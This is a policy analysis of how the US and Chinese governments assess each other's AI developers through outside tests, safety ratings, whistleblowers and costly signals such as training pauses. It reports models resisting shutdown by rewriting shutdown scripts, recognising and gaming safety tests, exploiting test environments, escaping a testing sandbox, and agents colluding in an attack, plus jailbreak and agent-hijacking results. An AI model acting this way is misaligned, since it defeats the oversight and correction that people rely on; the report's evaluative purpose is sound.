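A tester who has the weights can measure what a model can do, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and how easily someone could remove those refusals. The tester also knows that no hidden filter is affecting the results, which is why the security company CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model itself. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* links flaws in code R1 wrote to politically sensitive triggers. A programming test that didn't mention politics would have missed this, and DeepSeek was unlikely to report it.

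Access to a model's weights also makes tests easier to repeat. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that a provider can't change or withdraw an open model that people are already using. So two laboratories can run the same test on an unchanged model a year apart. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own work, requires access to the weights.

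But the weights contain no record of how the company decided to release the model, or whether anyone objected. Outsiders can also learn little from them about models still in training, or about closed Chinese models such as the most powerful version of Alibaba's flagship.

### American government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has published the most useful series of outside tests. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department couldn't decide what to do with them. So even American testing was partly hidden from the public, and the lack of a published result doesn't mean that nobody ran a test.

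CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its training to refuse harmful requests. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

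CAISI has since tested several newer models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The table shows four of its evaluations, the last of which it ran with the British institute.

| Model | Published | Abilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
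| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models | Not part of the evaluation |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | Refused most malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not prevent offensive hacking |

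Outside tests can correct a developer's own results, as the evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used some non-public tests and committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

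The difference was clearest on the tests that DeepSeek couldn't have seen. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have trained on material that resembled the public tests, or it may have chosen to report benchmarks that suited its model. In either case, a foreign government should be wary of estimating a model's hacking ability from the scores its developer chose to publish.

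To combine its benchmarks, CAISI uses a method originally developed for marking exams. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It then estimates the probability that the model solves the task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 had a 75% chance of solving it, V4 Pro would have about an 18% chance. Being "eight months behind" could therefore mean a large difference on hard tasks.

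### Reading CAISI's comparisons fairly

A comparison of safeguards depends on which filters were on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains its choices clearly. CAISI tested the American models with their filters off to measure abilities, and with the filters on to measure safeguards, because the public uses the models that way. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without added filters, because people would run them that way on their own computers.

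This is a reasonable way to find out which product is easier to misuse, but it doesn't show which company trained its model more carefully, because the American models had an extra layer of protection. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own hosted service, which it didn't test, might have given different results. An analyst should check the same details before quoting the 94% and 8% figures from 2025.

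The GLM-5.2 results also show why one test of refusals isn't enough. CAISI asked the model 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose, which is presumably the approach a criminal would choose.

CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, so not all Chinese models share the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's tests filled that gap.

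The joint test of Kimi K3 came out when it was most useful, while Moonshot could still change its mind about publishing the weights. Moonshot released the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no defenders and a deliberately planted route to the target, so the result shows that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected company, but not that it could attack a well-defended one.

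A Chinese official has good reason to ask whether CAISI is neutral. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This finding may matter to users but has little to do with catastrophic risk, and reporting it alongside the security results made those results easier for Beijing to dismiss. However, CAISI describes its methods in detail, and Chinese laboratories can rerun the public tests on the same weights, though not PortBench, because its tasks are secret.

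American politicians may also distrust a good result. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report that Chinese models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CrowdStrike's work on R1 suggests this is sometimes true. But the committee also compared Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, and a reader who starts from that comparison could dismiss any reassuring test by citing undetected risks. The claim is more useful when someone proposes a specific hidden behaviour and tests for it.

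### Tests by Chinese organisations

Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the version DeepSeek released on 13 August, is harder for a Chinese company to dismiss as foreign politics. DeepSeek commissioned it, and the two organisations agreed on the fee in advance so that it wouldn't depend on the findings. Concordia AI tested the model on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with an earlier V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

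The shutdown result attracted the most attention. In 40% of relevant cases, V4 Pro without guardrails rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. Guardrails reduced the rate to 12%. "Relevant cases" presumably means those in which the model had a chance to interfere, rather than all test runs. The 40% figure matters more to a foreign government worried about downloaded copies.

Another Chinese group had already found something similar. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that the safety controls on DeepSeek's latest model had improved. But the model was still able to switch off shutdown software, take advantage of weak monitoring and, in lengthy tasks, obey instructions that were meant to deceive it. This agreement makes the finding more credible, though the two groups may have used similar tests.

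Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. Its biological knowledge was more worrying, because the model beat expert or other human baselines on some tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

These findings expose a weakness in the policy DeepSeek published a week later. V4 Pro trailed the best open model in every risk area, so it could apparently have qualified for L1, the least demanding tier, even though it rewrote its shutdown scripts. DeepSeek's ordinary assessments might still have caught the problem, but the model's tier would not have signaled it.

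The assessment contains more information about jailbreaks than the developer's own documents. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks. Concordia AI concluded that a model with modest abilities can still be risky to release, especially without external guardrails.

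Concordia AI seems to have been fairly independent, since it published an embarrassing result about DeepSeek, its paying client. But DeepSeek chose the evaluator and the model, and the report came out more than three months after the release.

CAICT, the state think tank, tells foreigners less. It named the three developers in its July 2025 tests but usually doesn't name the models in which it finds high risks. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, and the government can presumably learn the names anyway. Foreign analysts can still learn from the findings that a Chinese state institution looks for risks and sometimes finds serious ones.

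### Models that notice the test

Chinese models also show what researchers call evaluation awareness, the problem that Anthropic reported with Mythos 5.2, which often suspected that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. The finding came from Neo Research, one of the few independent laboratories that systematically run Western safety tests on Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

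Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising two of the standard tests, including one on resistance to shutdown, and advised caution about those results. The 40% figure could therefore be too low, if the model suspected a test and behaved well to pass it, or too high, if it decided that the scenario was fictional and that rewriting the script would harm nobody. In Neo Research's tests, V4 Pro noted while reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

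Evaluation awareness affects some tests more than others. A model can't fake breaking into a server, so a successful attack is still good evidence of ability. But a model that recognizes a test could fail on purpose, or refuse a dangerous request that it would accept from a customer. Reassuring results therefore deserve more suspicion than results showing that a model has a dangerous ability.

Comparisons over time are also harder to interpret. If Chinese models of 2025 rarely detected that they were being tested and those of late 2026 often do, their safety scores could rise without the models becoming safer. The same problem may have inflated American models' scores in the earlier comparisons, because those models were already better at detecting tests.

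Models can also interfere with a test more directly. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government cyber-testing environment. Similar breaches had involved Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Evaluators have to read the records of a test as well as the score, because a good score may come from a model that found the answers without solving the problems.

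### How the AI Safety Index produces its grades

A government that can't run its own tests may turn to ratings. The best-known rating of American and Chinese developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it has a stake in the subject, but it leaves the grading to outside experts.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0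 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
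| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the highest overall grades are American, but the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, which is also American. The French company came last. No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

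DeepSeek's F is out of date because the company published its policy six months after the cutoff for evidence. The policy would mainly affect the grade for safety frameworks, which counts for a sixth of the total. If that grade rose from an F to a C, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by about 0.33, to roughly 0.80. That would probably move it from an F to a D-, about level with Z.ai and Alibaba. Poor grades in the other five areas would still keep its overall score low.

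The institute may not grade DeepSeek again soon. DeepSeek wasn't among the ten most capable companies when the institute chose whom to include in April, but the institute kept it for "one additional iteration". DeepSeek released V4 after that choice, so it may qualify again.

### The objection that the standards are Western

Chinese industry objects to Western organisations judging it by Western standards. Chinese companies report mainly to their regulators, while American companies have traditionally published documents to earn trust. An index built from public documents will therefore tend to give American companies higher scores, even if Chinese companies are equally careful.

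Several indicators support this objection. Five of the ten on information sharing are based on whether a company has joined or endorsed a voluntary initiative: the G7's reporting process, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, and the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. None covers the AIIA commitments, which most of the important Chinese developers signed. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, as do 16 of the survey's questions.

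The panel also leans towards the West, with six of its seven experts working in Britain, Canada or the United States. The seventh, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether Zeng graded Chinese companies more generously than the others did.

But the institute tried to correct for the problem by giving the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation in each area, so that they wouldn't expect Chinese companies to behave like American ones. The experts apparently gave some credit for that regulation. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba had published a safety framework, yet both received a D- in that category instead of an F, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment.

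The grades for current harms also count against the objection. This was the Chinese companies' best area, although Western bias might have been expected to hurt them there, because the grades depend heavily on safety benchmarks, several of them from American universities and non-profits. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, well above Meta and xAI and just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Chinese companies' worst results were in areas where the experts needed evidence about what the companies do, such as risk assessment.

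The objection is therefore fairly strong against the grades for information sharing and governance, but weak against those for risk assessment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work shows that testing for severe risks is not a uniquely Western idea, and Chinese companies can publish their results if they want to, as Tencent did for Hy4.

Answering the survey would help too, because a company that thinks an index misunderstands its practices can explain them there. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

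An analyst should quote the grade for the relevant area, not the overall grade. Alibaba's C- for current harms shows that its models did comparatively well on measured behaviour, and its F for risk assessment shows that the panel saw little evidence of testing for severe risks. Quoting only its overall D- would suggest that its models are nearly as bad as they could be.

### What employees, courts and investigators add

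Downloads and ratings can't show how people inside a company make decisions, but employees know, and some talk about it. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

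Robinson is an unusually valuable witness because foreign governments read the documents his team produced. He also gave up a senior job, so his criticism is probably sincere. But he could still be wrong, and "broken" is too general to contradict any particular sentence in a system card. An analyst should look for specific claims, such as that OpenAI left out a test result or that executives overruled a safety team, and compare them with what OpenAI published at the time. Without such details, the resignation is a reason to read OpenAI's documents more sceptically, but it doesn't prove that they are false.

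A company without a public critic may still have something to hide. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, so more witnesses may come forward.

Lawsuits can test a document more precisely, because whoever sues has to identify what the company promised or did wrong. In its case over the Hugging Face attack, California compares OpenAI's assurances of strict control with what its agents did. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath, and a court may publish some of that evidence. A Chinese government reader could then learn things that OpenAI would not have put in a system card.

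Other cases concern ordinary users. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The suits allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users killed themselves. Such cases can show how well a company monitors its products and responds to warnings, but they are much less useful for judging whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

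An outside investigation can establish facts faster than a court. After the Hugging Face attack, METR examined the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings are much better evidence about OpenAI's controls than a promise in a framework, and they are more specific than Robinson's criticism because they describe how a safeguard failed.

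Sometimes a direct question is enough to reveal what a company's documents leave out. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A reader of Anthropic's published rules would not have learned how little the company could know about whether they were followed.

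### Comparable sources in China

China has fewer public witnesses. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. No employee of a leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly resigned over its handling of severe risks, and there seems to be no Chinese equivalent of California's lawsuit. A foreign government can't tell from this silence whether employees have no serious complaints or expect trouble with their employer or the authorities if they speak.

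Anonymous sources partly fill the gap, as in the South China Morning Post's report on DeepSeek's undisclosed evaluations. Such reports can give an analyst something to check, but she can't judge whether an unnamed source was well placed to know or wanted to make DeepSeek look responsible.

Chinese regulators probably have the best evidence, because companies file their test results with them. An American official could ask a Chinese counterpart about a particular model, though the counterpart would have little reason to reveal a weakness in a national champion's model.

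Commissioned assessments are a more promising source. Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro shows that a Chinese organisation can publish an unflattering finding about a Chinese developer and name the model. If Alibaba and Moonshot commissioned similar reports, foreign readers could compare the companies' models on the same tests, though they still wouldn't learn who approved the releases.

Disclosures to investors may also help test what developers say about safety. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI. A listed company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business and can be penalized for misleading them. An analyst can compare what Z.ai tells shareholders about dangerous uses of its models with what it tells people who download them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed too, but AI safety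 is a much smaller concern for their investors.

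## Judging what each government can conclude about the other side

Outside tests can show what a model does, but a government also wants to know whether the developer would hold back a dangerous model. Nobody can observe that in advance, so officials have to infer it from what the company has published and done. Those actions are weaker evidence if a company that didn't care about safety could easily have done the same things.

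### Where the idea of a costly signal comes from

Political scientists use the idea of costly signals to explain how states that distrust each other can still communicate. A government that is ready to fight and one that is bluffing will both claim to be determined, so the claim doesn't help anyone tell them apart. In the 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, James Fearon described two ways for a government to make itself believed. It can sink costs, for example by moving an army to the border, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise it would be humiliated to break. Tying its hands does the government little harm as long as it keeps its word.

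Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also discussed instalment costs, which the sender incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but may recover later. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar.

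A training pause is a sunk cost, because the company can't get the time back. A safety framework ties a developer's hands, at least loosely, by committing it to future actions. Monitoring is an instalment cost, which continues for as long as the monitoring does and can be large. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during research takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

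A signal also has to deter insincere developers more than sincere ones. A new data centre costs billions of dollars, but careful and careless companies both build them, so a foreign government can learn nothing about safety from one.

### Sorting the documents by cost

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly from cheapest to most expensive for an insincere developer.

| Document or act | What it costs an insincere developer | Value as evidence of sincerity |
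|---|---|---|
| A document the law requires | Nothing beyond obeying the law | Very low |
| A signature on the Seoul or AIIA commitments | Some embarrassment if it breaks the promise | Low |
| A voluntary framework with vague thresholds | A few weeks of staff time | Low |
| A short delay in releasing weights while selling access | A little goodwill among users | Low to moderate |
| A framework with promises that outsiders can check | Bad publicity or penalties when a promise becomes inconvenient | Moderate |
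| A system card with unflattering results | Lost customers, and evidence for critics and courts | Moderate |
| An outside assessment that the developer can't veto | Control over what the public learns | Moderate to high |
| Removing a dangerous ability that customers want | A worse product | Moderate to high |
| A long training delay or a cancelled release | Time, revenue and perhaps the lead over competitors | High |

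A company can move between rows. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December promised a safety statement in every model card, which outsiders could check. The company took the file down within a day, so for now the policy hardly constrains it. Anthropic's framework contained a firm promise to pause, but the company replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic faced some criticism for the change but no penalty, which suggests that other developers' voluntary promises may not bind them very tightly either.

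The ranking also depends on the company. Moonshot gave up some performance on a hacking test, and that loss matters more to a start-up that needs customers than it would to Google.

### How far a signal should change a government's mind

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain developer would withhold a dangerous model. Call a developer that would do so sincere. If p is the analyst's starting belief, a is the share of sincere developers that would send a certain signal, and b is the share of insincere ones that would send it, then after seeing the signal the analyst should believe that the developer is sincere with probability

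p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The formula is easier to follow with 200 imaginary developers, half of them sincere. If 90% of the sincere developers and 80% of the insincere ones publish a framework, 170 will publish, 90 of them sincere. An analyst who sees a framework should therefore raise the probability that its developer is sincere from 50% to 90/170, or 53%. If 40% of the sincere developers and 10% of the insincere ones would accept a costly training delay, 50 will delay, 40 of them sincere, so a delay raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

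Silence has to be judged against what other developers in the same country do. The table uses invented numbers throughout.

| What the analyst sees | Sincere developers that do this | Insincere developers that do this | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework, where most developers publish one | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| No framework, where most publish one | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| No framework, where few publish one | 80% | 90% | 47% |
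| A framework, where few publish one | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| A costly training delay | 40% | 10% | 80% |

If these numbers are roughly right, American officials shouldn't infer much from a Chinese company's silence, since most sincere Chinese developers would be silent too. An American framework shouldn't reassure Chinese officials much. DeepSeek's decision to publish would be stronger evidence of sincerity than a similar decision by an American company, provided that DeepSeek restores the policy.

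Reasonable people who start with different beliefs about a developer's sincerity can see the same evidence and still disagree. An American hawk who gives a Chinese developer only a 10% chance of being sincere should raise that to 31% after a costly delay, but to just 11% after the developer publishes a safety framework in a country where most developers publish one. A hawk who doesn't change the estimate at all after a costly delay is ignoring evidence.

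It is also easy to count one signal several times. Ten news stories about one delay are still evidence of one delay.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI has paused training at least twice. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

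The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) that the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, and that OpenAI had already disclosed it before publishing *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Some readers of the November document could mistake the pause it describes for a new one. An internal research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated and improved its defences. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the company's second pause in three months.

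Anthropic's delay was new in November. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready by then. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees moved to safety work, and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

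Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is an instalment cost because it recurs with each new model.

Anthropic's delay is probably better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI paused after serious failures, and even an insincere company would have had good reasons to stop after its agents attacked another business, including the risk of lawsuits. Suppose that 90% of sincere developers and 70% of insincere ones would pause after such an incident. An analyst who initially saw a 50% chance that a developer was sincere should raise that only to 56% after seeing it pause. Anthropic was not responding to such an incident when it delayed, although it had disclosed milder ones of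 its own in July.

Even so, Anthropic's delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. The company can presumably use the idle chips to serve customers or do safety research, and a developer with a lead risks less by waiting. Outsiders also cannot rule out an ordinary technical reason for the delay. Chinese readers raised this problem about OpenAI in August. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that some people online called OpenAI's security work a black box or suspected marketing. One commenter wondered whether other laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

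That is a fair worry, but OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. 刘 noted that its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, and that investors were disappointed. A company in that position loses more by pausing. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and thought the pause would affect only later ones, so most of the cost to investors would have come later.

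Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with them. If the evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to train in November and chose not to, the delay would be much stronger evidence. Beijing might not completely trust an American evaluator such as METR, but it would be relying on someone other than the company.

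### How each side has read the other in practice

Amodei's first call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), shows how a document can persuade some foreign readers and make others more suspicious. In mid-September, he called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

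Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. He wasn't proposing to stop training, and he thought a coordinated slowdown could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

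China Daily, a state newspaper, responded within days. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026) reports that the newspaper called the proposal "a response to Chinese competition" and said its purpose was "to blunt China’s AI advance". One article does not represent all Chinese views, but it is a useful example of how a Chinese official might react.

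The suspicion has some basis in the text, since Amodei promised American readers that they would keep their lead and still wants export controls on chips.

But this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere about the danger. An American who feared a disaster and also distrusted Beijing would support export controls, and so would one who only wanted to beat Chinese competitors. His support is therefore almost useless for telling the two apart. The parts of the plan that burden Anthropic are more informative, and in September the evaluators were almost the only such part. The training delay came 11 weeks later, so a Chinese analyst who dismissed the September essay as empty talk should have reconsidered in November.

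Some Americans were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He welcomed regulation but didn't want the industry to police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took a more mixed view, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

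Chinese reactions to the underlying danger have also varied. Thorbecke notes that officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, while Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called for international cooperation on AI that improves itself. Tang's view on this point is close to Amodei's.

Western researchers have tended to look for common ground in Chinese documents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on matters such as transparency to users.

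The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people. An analyst judging sincerity should also rely on domestic documents where possible, since a company or government has more reason to flatter foreigners in a document written for them. But similar wording is still easy to produce. The later record of Chinese signers shows that a company can adopt shared wording without publishing what it promised. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before either the Seoul or the AIIA commitments. The study is a better guide to what the two governments could discuss than to what any developer would do.

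### The four questions, answered for each side

The table gives the best available answers, as of early December 2026, to the questions a foreign government asks about a developer.

| Question | Washington reading Chinese developers | Beijing reading American developers |
|---|---|---|
| What does it test for? | **Partly known.** All public chatbots go through content tests. DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai have disclosed some work on severe risks | **Known** for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; partly known for Meta and xAI |
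| What result would make it hold a model back? | **Unknown** for most; partly known for DeepSeek | **Partly known.** The thresholds are mostly verbal, and some depend on competitors |
| Who decides? | **Unknown** for most; partly known for DeepSeek | **Partly known.** Anthropic and OpenAI identify the decision-makers, but Google doesn't |
| Does it do what it says? | **Partly known.** Outsiders can test the models, but most companies have promised little that anyone could check | **Partly known.** Investigators, courts and former employees reveal some conduct, but Beijing can't confirm a training pause |

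Overall, the Chinese government knows more about American developers than the US government knows about Chinese ones, mainly because American companies describe their decisions. Chinese officials could predict roughly which kinds of test result would worry OpenAI and who would discuss them. US officials could not make the same predictions about Alibaba, although they can test many of its models directly.

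An American official would therefore gain most from a short document in which a Chinese company states its thresholds and names the person or committee that applies them. A Chinese official already has such documents from American companies and would gain more from access to those companies' models, or from a trustworthy report by someone who has had that access.

DeepSeek's policy gives a better answer than Google's framework to the question of who decides. But while the policy is offline, an American official should treat it as better evidence of what DeepSeek was considering in December than of what the company will do next year.

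### What neither set of documents covers

Developers' published rules hardly cover military work. Even Anthropic's chief executive didn't know how the American military had used the company's system in a strike, and Chinese filings exclude military research. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the November summit that the two leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Thorbecke, who describes the summit's outcome as thin, reports that neither government has published a way to check this. The absence of military risks from a system card is therefore not evidence that the system poses none, since the card covers other subjects.

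Unreleased models are nearly as hard to see. Reading system cards would not have warned Beijing about the OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September. California receives only confidential summaries of the risks from such models, and Chinese companies don't have to file them.

Governments also test and direct developers in ways that their rivals can't see. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes classified tests that the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have run on Anthropic's models since April 2024, looking for nuclear and radiological risks. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the American government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, so that agencies can test its hacking abilities against a secret benchmark. A Chinese analyst can't tell which models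 went through this process or what happened if one did badly.

Readers on both sides have trouble judging from company documents how the other government might intervene. No Chinese company's documents describe how it would respond if Beijing told it to release or withhold a model. Nothing in Anthropic's framework would have led a Chinese reader to expect the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5, which used export rules to try to stop foreigners from using the model.

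### What the government talks could add

The two governments have agreed to talk about these problems, but their agreements so far contain little detail. At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The Asia Society noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington made no parallel statement. When Xi visited Washington in September, this time the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

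These announcements are weak evidence of either government's intentions, because both leaders gave up very little by making them and neither has yet had to share anything embarrassing. They would become better evidence if one government used the channel to report an accident that the other could not have discovered by itself.

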